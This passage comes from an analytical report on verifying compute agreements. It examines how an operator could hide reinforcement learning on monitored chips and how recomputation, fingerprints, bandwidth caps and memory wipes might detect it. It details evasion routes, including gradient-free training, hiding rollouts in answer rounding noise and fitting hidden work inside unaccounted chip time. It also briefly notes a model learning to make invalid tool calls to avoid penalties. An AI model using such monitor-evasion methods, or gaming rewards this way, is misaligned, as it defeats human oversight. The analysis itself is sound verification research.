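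Evolution strategies use compute much less efficiently in pre-training. Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a very small language model using over a million copies of it, which took about 180 times as many chip-hours as training a comparable model with gradients. Evolution strategies therefore seem more relevant to rules on post-training than to rules on large pre-training runs. None of these studies used a model with more than 14 billion weights, and none of the language-model tasks above required long sequences of actions.

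### What would be left to detect

Suppose the operator in the running example replaced gradients with EGGROLL and ran each of the 8,192 rollouts in a step on a copy of the model with its own noise. Combining the noise into an update would take two operations per weight for each copy, the same as generating one more token per rollout. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an eight-chip server could finish in about a sixth of a second at 40% of peak speed. It isn't known whether a model of this size would learn as much from the same number of rollouts as it would with gradients.

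The table compares one step of this hypothetical run with the two gradient methods.

| Trace | Full fine-tuning | Adapter with 13 parameters | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass and stored activations | Yes | Yes | None |
| Arithmetic for the update | 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations | About 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 5 × 10¹⁴ on each server |
| Gradients and optimizer state | 448 gigabytes | Under 200 bytes | None in the simplest version |
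| Data that servers must exchange | 64 gigabytes of gradients | 26 bytes | One score per copy |
| Change to the weights | Measurable in roughly 5% to 12% of them | A small addition | Measurable in 96% to 98% of them |

The ranges in the last row come from the smaller models that Abdi et al. and Hoy et al. measured. Exchanging so little data also matters for runs spread over several sites.

Evolution strategies avoid the energy cost of the backward pass, which Rahman and Tajdari considered unavoidable. They may also lack the optimizer dip that Gargiulo and Kulp looked for. All four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises used gradients, and neither their study nor Kimpson's reports any gradient-free training, so it appears that no one has tested whether evolution strategies can be detected on a monitored chip. A classifier that has learned to recognise backward passes would probably label nearly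 all of an evolution strategies run as inference.

Some physical traces might remain. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, the chips repeatedly generate billions of random numbers and rewrite every weight, which ordinary inference never does. For the 32-billion-parameter model, reading and writing all the weights on an eight-chip server would take at least 5 milliseconds each time. EGGROLL avoids rewriting the weights for each copy, and its extra multiplications resemble those of a service that runs many customers' LoRA adapters at once. A detector built from recordings of only the plain declared model might pick up these multiplications, but one built from recordings that also included such a service might not. Recording both methods with a power probe would be fairly cheap, since a single chip is enough.

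The changed weights are much stronger evidence, because after one update a fingerprint of the main weights no longer matches the declared model. Each copy contains noise, so it differs from the declared model even before the first update, although in EGGROLL the noise stays outside the main weights.

The model's outputs also change, even on tasks the operator did not train for. Hoy and colleagues measured how far training on maths shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. The shift was 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO, although such differences varied a lot between runs. If an operator served the trained model to customers, a verifier who recomputed ordinary requests might therefore detect evolution strategies more easily than GRPO. If customers still received answers from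 the declared model, the verifier would not detect the training this way unless it could also sample the outputs that the perturbed copies produced for training.

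## Updates computed on other chips

An operator can generate rollouts on the monitored chips and compute every weight update somewhere else. The monitored chips then never run a backward pass, so better sensors would not help a classifier find one. The verifier can still monitor data transfers between the two sites, because rollouts have to leave the monitored chips and new weights have to reach them.

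In the running example, each step produces 65.5 million tokens, which take up about 200 megabytes at three bytes each, or less if the operator discards uninformative rollouts. The new weights take up 64 gigabytes, more than 300 times as much. Generating rollouts and computing updates on separate chips works in practice, since Jaghouar and colleagues collected their rollouts over the internet from computers they did not control.

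### The size of the hidden site

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer considers a developer with 95% of its computing power under verification and 5% in secret data centres. Clymer thinks a government could hide that much, because intelligence agencies' past counts of assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. The verified chips would generate rollouts and the secret ones would compute updates.

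This division suits reinforcement learning. Under the efficiency assumptions used earlier, training on a token takes three eighths as much chip time as generating it. The hidden 5% could therefore train on about one rollout in seven, and many operators discard a large share of their rollouts anyway.

For a run as small as the example, the hidden site could be tiny. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the institute's draft agreement, under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI recently added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site with exactly 16 H100s would stay within both limits and could easily hold the example's 512 gigabytes of training state. It would take about 33 minutes to train on all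 the rollouts from one step, but the monitored chips take seven and a half minutes per step, so to keep up it would have to train on fewer than a quarter of the rollouts.

The draft also covers smaller groups of chips that work together over a network, so the arrangement would be illegal, but it would be hard to find. MIRI expects whistleblowers, surprise inspections and early tracking of existing chips to expose secret networks, partly because a frontier-scale run would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites. That reason is weaker for two servers in one room, which would need very few people.

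### What a bandwidth cap stops

Clymer describes two ways to restrict communication. Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks and leave ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes a second. They could also install simple devices on the remaining cables to confirm that each rack sends and receives no more than 100 kilobytes a second.

The lower figure comes from an estimate of what permitted inference needs. Google had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack of 100 H100s, that comes to about 6,200 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes, a second. Clymer's text gives 12 billion tokens a second, which must be a slip, although its figure of 20 kilobytes is right.

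That average may be too low for a busy rack. At the generation speed in the running example, 100 chips produce about 78,000 tokens a second, or 230 kilobytes before compression. To stay under the cap, an operator would have to compress the rollouts or discard more than half of them, but a permitted service running at the same speed would also exceed it.

Like the limit between pods described earlier, the cap works well against ordinary training that spans many racks. Sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take 28 hours, so 1,000 such exchanges would take more than three years, and Clymer expects a frontier run to need thousands. Sending new weights for rollouts is much easier under the cap, as the table shows.

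| What has to reach each rack | Size | Time at 100 megabytes a second | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights in the running example | 64 gigabytes | 11 minutes | 7.4 days |
| One part of a model split into independent experts | 3 gigabytes | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| The LoRA addition in the running example | 0.32 gigabytes | 3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| An adapter with 13 numbers | 26 bytes | Almost none | Almost none |

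Clymer's 3-gigabyte case assumes that the operator splits a 100-gigabyte model into about 32 experts, each of which fits on one rack and works without the others. Clymer argues that a refresh every few hours would probably not harm training much.

At the pace of the running example, the hidden site would complete about 67 steps while one set of weights was in transit, more than the 64 at which training broke down for Piché and colleagues. An operator who stopped at 32 steps, which worked in their test, and waited for fresh rollouts could still take about 92 optimizer steps a day, so the delay would not prevent training by an operator willing to go more slowly.

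The small adapters described in the previous section avoid most of the delay because the declared model is already on the rack and only the adapter has to be sent.

A limit on cables also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and a full day of rollouts from the example takes up only about 38 gigabytes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore assumes that guards or cameras monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch, and that sensors watch for suspicious radio and sound signals.

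### Three thresholds

Clymer concludes that the existing proposals would hardly slow reinforcement learning, and that a verifier would need to achieve at least one of the following:

- **Accounting for chip use.** Declared inference explains more than 95% of the computation or memory on the monitored chips.
- **Memory wipes.** The verifier erases the chips' memory every few minutes, before new weights can finish arriving.
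- **Accurate recomputation.** Checks on outputs leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden data.

Clymer expected any one of these to delay training by at least a year, unless AI systems were already speeding up research on ways around them. As far as Clymer knew when writing the analysis, nobody had demonstrated a system that reached any of the three thresholds. According to a later, more optimistic note, engineers could develop the measures at short notice, and recomputation and memory checks would probably work.

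These thresholds are for a developer who devotes almost all of its declared chips to one secret run. The example run uses only 186 of 10,000 registered chips (1.9%) for rollouts, so it can fit into gaps that would be too small for a frontier run.

### Re-running a sample of the outputs

Recomputation has five steps:

1. **Declare.** The operator commits to a fingerprint of the model, the software and the rules for choosing tokens.
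2. **Record.** Devices on the network cables hash and timestamp everything that goes in or out. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier gets only the hashes.
3. **Draw.** The verifier later picks some requests at random. The operator has to produce the originals, which must match the hashes.
4. **Re-run.** A trusted computer runs the declared model on each prompt and answer.
5. **Test.** Software measures how far the recorded answers differ from what the declared model would have written.

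*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would do the recording. The draw needs to be random because an operator who could predict it would cheat only on the requests that weren't drawn.

The re-run takes much less chip time than the original inference. The answer already exists, so the computer can process the whole text in one prefill and get the model's predictions for every position at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens a second as decode, so checking 1% of the traffic would take about 0.2% to 0.3% as much chip time as generating all of it.

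One reader of Clymer's analysis objected that a re-run would mean sharing the model's weights with an adversary. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses this by placing the re-run in a sealed environment at the operator's site that releases only an agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need even for that, because it shows that a computation is correct without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

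Two things complicate the comparison. First, a language model usually picks its tokens at random, so a second run would normally produce different text. Second, even if both runs use the same random numbers, small rounding differences can change the result. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they always took the most likely token.

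### Sharing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues deal with the first obstacle by using the same random seed for both runs. Many inference programs choose the token *i* with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token, *T* is the temperature (which sets how random the output is) and *g*ᵢ is a random number that depends on the seed. A verifier with the seed can calculate the same *g*ᵢ. If the verifier's best token is *v* and the recorded one is *c*, the mismatch is

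*δ* = (ℓᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ) − (ℓ_c + *T* *g*_c)

The difference between the totals, *δ*, is zero when the tokens agree, which they did more than 98% of the time in the honest runs. Rounding could easily explain totals of 12.40 and 12.38, but if the totals are 12.40 and 9.10, the declared model almost certainly didn't produce that token. The software limits the influence of extreme values and averages *δ* over many tokens.

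Karvonen and colleagues used three models of 8 to 30 billion weights to generate up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each number is the chance that a batch of altered output scores higher than a batch of honest output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens tested | Wrong seed | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Stored keys and values rounded to 8 bits | Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 |
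|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test performs less well when false alarms have to be rare. The score for 8-bit keys and values, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, was 0.59 at 300 tokens, 0.93 at 3,000 and 1 at 10,000.

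The honest runs used several kinds of chips and server arrangements, which made small changes harder to detect. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, it needed only a few thousand tokens to detect every change, including the higher temperature. One other inference program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit version did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for this model. An agreement would therefore have to specify the software as well as the model.

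None of the tested changes came from training. Rounding every weight to 4 bits is a crude alteration, whereas reinforcement learning can leave most weights almost unchanged. The table therefore shows that the method works, but not how many tokens it would take to recognise a model after a weight refresh.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A model's internal values contain much more information than the chosen token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. The verifier recalculates the values and counts how many have the wrong exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size.

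In tests with different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 such errors out of 128, while runs with a different model or an instruction added to the prompt had at least 67. The threshold of 38 therefore classified every run correctly. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates to a fine-tuned model, which a verifier would need to detect here, would be significantly harder to detect.

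Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints made by compressing the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to recognise the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly, and 16 were enough to recognise the version with 8-bit keys and values. The operator has to change its software to save these fingerprints, while the seed-based test needs only the text and the seeds.

A fingerprint shows that the declared model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. An operator could generate a rollout with an updated model, run the declared model over the finished text and submit a valid fingerprint. The extra prefill would take little compute. The verifier therefore also needs the seed-based test, because the updated model would sometimes sample tokens that the declared model would not have sampled with the same random numbers.

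Without shared seeds, the verifier could still check whether the text looks likely under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler test by adjusting the altered model's temperature until its text looked as likely, on average, as text from the declared model.

### How many tokens a small update would take

An idealised calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the declared model gives a token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the updated model gives it *q*(*x*). The evidence that the updated model wrote a text is the product of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) over all the tokens, and its logarithm is

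Σ ln[*q*(*x*ₜ) / *p*(*x*ₜ)]

If the updated model did write the text, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence between the two models. With a divergence of 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), evidence of 100 to 1 takes an average of

ln(100) / 0.001 ≈ 4,600 tokens

This is just over half of one rollout in the running example, but about half of all samples of that length would give weaker evidence. For such small divergences, the variance of the sum is about twice its mean, so a verifier who wants a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1 needs about 13,000 tokens. Smaller updates require more tokens. If a single training step changed the model by only 0.00001 nats per token, reaching 100 to 1 would take 460,000 tokens on average.

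Real tests differ from this calculation mainly because the verifier doesn't have the updated model and so cannot calculate *q*. It can only check whether the text fits the declared model, not whether another known model fits better. Rounding noise, which the calculation ignores, weakens the test further.

Shared random numbers recover much of what is lost. In theory, a divergence of 0.001 nats could change up to about 4% of the tokens chosen with the same seed, or far fewer. Suppose rounding alone changes 1% of tokens and the update raises this to 2%. An honest 8,000-token answer would then have about 80 mismatches, and a rollout of the same length about 160. If the errors were independent, these counts would have standard deviations of only about 9 and 13, so the verifier could easily tell them apart.

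Testing each answer separately works much better than measuring the mismatch rate over all traffic. Suppose the operator sends its rollouts out as if they were customer answers, and they make up 1.9% of the traffic. The overall mismatch rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.02%, and the verifier would need several million tokens to notice the change. But a random sample of 160 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one rollout, and a single rollout could be enough for detection when answers are tested separately.

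The operator could respond by generating shorter rollouts or splitting long ones so that they look like separate requests. The verifier could then group answers by server or by user. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that no single grouping is right, because the defender doesn't know how an attacker will spread the data.

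Rollouts from before the first weight refresh will still match, because the declared model wrote them.

### Removing the noise

If the re-run could reproduce every output exactly, a verifier would not need these statistics, because a single difference would show that something had changed. Several projects in 2026 suggest that exact reproduction is possible.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips can reproduce outputs to the last bit without slower settings. The operator must record details such as the chip type, the exact weights and the number of requests processed together. The software must not use floating-point atomic functions, which can add numbers in an unpredictable order. The verifier can then use the same type of chip or imitate its rounding in software.

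Other systems prevent a request's output from depending on the rest of its batch. *BlockLock* (2026) does this by keeping the shape of every batch fixed. The table shows how often repeated runs of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two chips gave identical results.

| Requests in the batch | Ordinary padded batches | *BlockLock* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 100% |
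| 8 | 21.8% | 100% |

*Vosti* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to guarantee identical scores for every token when the batch or schedule changes. The guarantee also holds when one run calculates a position during decode and the other during prefill, so a verifier can re-run a finished answer quickly and still expect an exact match. The guarantee applies to a fixed model on a fixed hardware and software setup, so each software update would need a new declaration.

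Software whose results don't depend on the batch slows inference by an uncertain amount. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). That seems far from the best possible result, since DeepSeek-V4 already runs with such software, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*.

Exact reproduction would make the size of an update much less important. If the operator had to commit to a hash of the model's internal values with each answer, even an adapter with 13 numbers would almost certainly change the hash. The verifier would still need the seed-based test, because a hash has the same weakness as a fingerprint. But the main uncertainty would be whether the random sample included a rollout, which a larger sample can reduce.

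None of these exact systems appears to have been tested against an operator actively hiding a trained model. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by training a model for 1, 10 and 100 steps, serving each version as the original, and measuring how many answers a verifier has to check to detect the switch.

### Rollouts hidden in permitted answers

An operator who expects recomputation can hide the rollouts in genuine customer answers by choosing between tokens that rounding noise makes equally plausible. The answers still read normally, and a partner outside the building decodes the rollouts from them.

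Rinberg and colleagues studied this method as a way to steal a model's weights. In their experiments, noise left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions offers a choice between two tokens, an answer can carry about 0.02 bits of hidden data per token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could otherwise carry about 17 bits, so only about 0.1% of the capacity remains. This simplified bound assumes, for example, that the receiver doesn't know the random seed and that the operator has little time to search for answers with more choices.

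With fewer assumptions, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the possible amount for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the abstract gives it as below 0.01 and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%, a hundredfold difference.

Rollouts are far smaller than the weights, so a limit that protects the weights may not stop training. Suppose the other 9,814 chips in the example serve customers at the same speed as the chips that generate rollouts. Together they would produce about 7.7 million tokens a second, compared with 146,000 for the rollouts. The next table shows how many rollouts could leave the site in the answers sent to customers.

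| Share of customer traffic that can carry hidden data | Share of rollouts that can leave |
|---|---|
| 1%, Clymer's figure for current prototypes | 53% |
| 0.5%, the limit from Rinberg and colleagues | 26% |
| 0.01%, Clymer's threshold | 0.5% |

At 0.5%, the hidden site with 16 H100s would receive about as many rollouts as it could use. Compression would let the operator send more. The rollouts would first have to reach the servers that answer customers, so caps on traffic between racks would make them harder to send.

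At a threshold of 0.01%, the operator could send out only about one rollout in 190. Clymer cites a study in which reinforcement learning began to work less well when it used one rollout in 16, so this threshold would probably be effective even against the small run. The same result casts doubt on Clymer's claim that keeping only the best 1% would do little harm at today's level of noise. The operator might instead send a short summary of each rollout, such as its score and seed, and have the hidden site regenerate the text, but repeating that work would defeat the purpose of using the monitored chips.

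Exact reproduction would leave the operator no choice between tokens. The operator could still try to send data through the timing of answers, which Rinberg and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

### Work beside the declared work

Even if every output matches, the chips may also have done other work. A server can answer a hospital's questions correctly and generate rollouts at the same time without changing the recorded answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs for randomly chosen parts of an inference, but a proof that a replay is correct is not evidence that the original run on the chip took place.

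The verifier can try to close this gap by calculating how much chip time the declared requests should have taken and comparing it with the time available. Clymer would require the requests to explain more than 95% of that time. With less than 5% left for hidden use, the monitored chips would add little to what a developer could already generate on secret chips. But the run in the example uses only 1.9% of the chips, so it could fit within the unexplained 5%.

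Chip time is also a poor measure of work during decode, because all the answers in a batch share one reading of the weights. An operator could add 32 rollouts to a batch of 32 customer answers without taking much more time. If the verifier accepted the time that 32 answers normally take, it could miss as much hidden generation as the operator declared. If it assumed that every chip always ran full batches, an honest service with few customers at night would fail the test. Re-running the declared work narrows the earlier power bound, but a run this small could still fit within it.

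Rounding may provide better evidence because it can depend on the number of requests in a batch. If an operator claims a batch of 32 but ran 64, the customer answers may contain the wrong rounding pattern. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* points out that software that makes results independent of the batch removes this evidence. Such software makes recomputation easier, so a verifier may have to choose between easier recomputation and a check on batch size.

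Memory is harder to share undetected than chip time. On a server with eight H100s, a second full copy of the 32-billion-parameter model would take up 64 of the 640 gigabytes of memory. If the verifier could account for 95% of the memory, only 32 gigabytes would be unaccounted for, and the copy would not fit. Memory checks are therefore probably more useful than chip-time accounting against an operator who runs a secret model beside the declared one.

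A LoRA addition would fit easily, since it can use the weights already there. The operator would also need memory for the rollouts' keys and values. Spread over all 10,000 chips, those for the 8,192 rollouts in one step would take up about 1% to 2% of the memory, which is also within the 5% allowance.

### Wiping the memory

Periodic wipes would remove undeclared weights even if the verifier had not found them. In Clymer's version, the operator fills the memory with random-looking data, and the verifier requests parts of it and times the responses, much as in the memory test by Monfared and colleagues. The operator then reloads the declared model through a fast connection that accepts only approved weights.

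The wipe would have to cover all but about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 B100 chips to leave no room for even a one-gigabyte model. Clymer doubted this was practical, because some memory may be invisible to the verifier or controlled by built-in software. The LoRA addition in the example would take up less than 0.002% of that memory.

A wipe every few minutes would stop the 3-gigabyte expert, which needs 8.3 hours to arrive. Clymer calculates that a model would have to be split into parts of about 5 megabytes for each to arrive within a minute, and knew of no strong model divided so finely. An operator that trains adapters doesn't need to divide the model, because the approved reload restores the original weights after every wipe. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 6 megabytes and could then arrive within a minute. The operator could hide an even smaller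 adapter in prompts it wrote itself.

Frequent wipes would also disrupt the permitted service. A long answer can take many minutes to generate, and each wipe would erase its stored keys and values. To continue, the server would have to process the prompt and the unfinished answer again. This prefill is fairly quick, but the server also has to fill its memory, respond to the verifier's queries and reload the model, and it can't serve users during that time.

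## Permitted inference that feeds or contains learning

Even if the checks described so far revealed every operation the 10,000 registered chips performed and every weight they held, the verifier might still be unable to tell whether the state had broken the agreement. The operator may later train on the service's answers, the service may change weights while it answers, or the system may improve without any weight change. Whether any of these counts as training depends on how the agreement defines training.

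### Training on saved answers

When the state's model answers a hospital's question, the chips perform inference for a real customer, and recomputation confirms that the declared model wrote the answer. The operator can save the answer, score it months later and train on it at another site. Unlike the hidden rollouts in the previous section, such answers take no extra chip time, and the operator may not yet have decided to train on them when the chips produced them.

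Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, openly trains on its customers' use. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the programmers' reactions become rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it has an expected reward of

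0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training teaches the model to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for about 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. A new version can go live about every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but the updates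 clearly changed the model's behaviour, sometimes in unwanted ways. For example, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the software discarded examples with invalid calls instead of penalising them.

A state with a large permitted service would have plenty of data. Even two billion tokens would be about 30 times as many as the chips generate in one step of the running example. At the speed assumed in the previous section, the state's customer service would produce that many in under five minutes. The operator also doesn't need to have pre-trained the model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a later version, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot.

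Keeping the data fresh is harder. Jain points out that this kind of update needs samples from the current model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. On registered chips, each new version would have a different fingerprint. If the state instead kept serving the declared model and trained a private copy elsewhere, the saved answers would become outdated as the copy changed. Piché and colleagues found that training breaks down when rollouts are too old, so a frozen service probably can't support a long reinforcement learning run by itself. The operator could still train the copy to imitate the answers that customers liked, which doesn't require fresh samples. Customers also reward only what they want, so a state that wanted a model to find software flaws would learn most from a permitted service that reviews code.

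### Weights that change during a request

In test-time training, a model learns from the text it is processing. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which are specific to one piece of text and change as the model reads it, from slow parameters, which stay fixed.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use this method for long prompts. After every 1,000 tokens, the chip measures how well the model predicted them, runs a backward pass and changes some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers. A prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore involves 128 weight updates, and the model also learns from its own output after every 1,000 tokens it generates. Storing the prompt in the weights means the model doesn't have to look back at every earlier token. On an H100, a model with 3 billion weights read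 the prompt 2.7 times as fast as a standard model did. But it was much worse at recalling details, finding a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model.

A full backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so going back through only a quarter of the layers increases the arithmetic for reading a prompt by up to half. Tandon and colleagues run these updates with the same software that developers use for ordinary training. A detector that looks for backward passes could correctly detect them and raise an alarm on every long prompt.

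Other methods change weights without a backward pass through the model. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update one matrix *W* in some of the layers after each chunk of text:

*W* ← *W* + *ηV*ᵀ*Z*

Here *Z* holds the matrix's inputs, *V* holds target values computed from the tokens, and *η* is the step size. The update adds only one large multiplication, which takes about as much arithmetic as applying *W*. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of long-text tests from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. The software restores the original weights at the end of each document.

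A commercial service would have to keep each customer's fast weights separate. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by labelling each set with its owner and a version number, while all requests share the same base model. In the main test, which ran eight requests on one chip, only 32 of the 4,096 token-generation steps changed any weights. A verifier could use the version records to check that fast weights disappear when a request ends, but the operator's software produces those records. The operator could also copy the weights before deleting them, or start the next request from them. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which keeping the changes from one input to the next worked much better than resetting them.

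A single request can contain a whole reinforcement learning run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b one hard problem at a time, such as making a chip program run faster. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 attempts, a program scored them, and the software used the scores to update a LoRA adapter. The system then returned the best attempt. Its best chip program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition.

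At an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, one run costs about $500 and generates about 410 million tokens, about the same number as six steps of the running example. The user wants the solution, so the operator can delete the LoRA addition afterwards. The addition may be of little use on other problems, because the method optimises for just one. But a state could define the "problem" as finding the flaws in 512 different programs and keep the addition for its next request. A series of such requests would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

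The learning can also take place in a different model from the one that does most of the computation. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest high-level changes, while a much larger, fixed model writes the solutions. The large model would pass every fingerprint check, and the small one might fit on a site too small to require registration.

### Improvement stored as text

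*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent team at Tencent, imitates reinforcement learning without changing any weights. The model answers each practice question five times, and the software scores the answers. When some answers succeed and others fail, the model compares them and writes a short lesson about what worked. It then adds the lesson to a library, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one. Later prompts include the whole library.

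The team ran three passes over 100 maths problems for about $18. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could also run code, improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 one. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the larger gain is fewer than two extra problems. The practice does seem to matter, because lessons the model wrote without it gave no improvement.

Changing the weights still works much better than storing lessons, though it costs far more. The paper lists four reinforcement learning projects that raised a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 29.6% to between 56.7% and 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, for $10,000 to $20,000 each. Stored lessons raised another Qwen model of the same size from 29.1% to 33.5%, for about $4. In a small web-search test, a third model of that size did slightly worse with lessons than without.

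A verifier who recomputes the outputs will find that they match, because the lessons are part of the recorded prompt. The finished library of lessons is ordinary text, much like instructions an employee might write after reading customer complaints. Anyone writing a rule against it would have to define which edits to a prompt count as learning.

### Three ways to write the rule

An agreement could ban weight changes that outlast a request, restrict what operators do with generated text, or require them to declare every workload.

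| Rule | What the verifier would need to see | What it would miss | Legitimate uses it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban lasting weight changes | All weights and additions before and after requests, and any copies that leave | Stored lessons, and training on saved answers at hidden sites | Model upgrades, additions for individual customers, products that learn from use |
| Restrict the use of generated data | Where answers are stored, who reads them and what training sites use | Copies that customers pass on, and learning from text that people wrote | Quality checks, investigations of misuse, research with synthetic data |
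| Require every workload to be declared | All chip time and memory, matched to declared jobs | Later use of the answers, and lessons inside declared prompts | Experiments, confidential work, frequent software updates |

The ban on lasting changes is the easiest to check on registered chips, since the verifier can compare fingerprints, and it allows test-time training that resets. But the agreement would have to define when a request ends, because an AI agent might work on one task for months. Limiting updates per request wouldn't solve this, because a limit high enough for Tandon and colleagues' method, which makes 128 updates to read a long document, would also allow the complete reinforcement learning run by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which makes only 50.

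A restriction on generated data is the only one of the three that directly covers saved answers. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the verifier would have to follow the text after it leaves the chip, which would intrude on customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. The restriction also conflicts with recomputation, which requires the operator to keep requests and answers that would make a good training set. The two sides could keep these in sealed storage and delete them after the check, but then the operator couldn't use them to fix faults.

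Requiring declarations means the verifier doesn't have to work out the purpose of an unknown job, and it suits a detector trained to recognize declared work. Test-time training would weaken that detector, because inspectors would have to include its weight updates in the recordings of permitted work, and other training could then pass as permitted work. Declarations also need independent checks, which existing rules lack. In an earlier paper on hardware, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves.

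For the state in the example, declarations combined with a ban on lasting weight changes would probably work best, since a verifier can check compliance with both at the registered site. A restriction on data could accompany them, but it would depend on inspections and whistleblowers. The combination would still allow improvement through stored lessons and would not stop a hidden site from training on saved answers.

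### Whether the line will hold

Training and inference may become harder to separate as methods develop. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that AI systems increasingly gain capability after training, through repeated attempts, longer reasoning, tools and memory. For example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more work at inference. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts only training, so the model trained with 10²⁴ would fall below it. Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

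The mathematics of the two activities already overlaps. Some language models keep their memory of a text in a matrix *S* and update it at every token:

*S* ← *S* − *η*(*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

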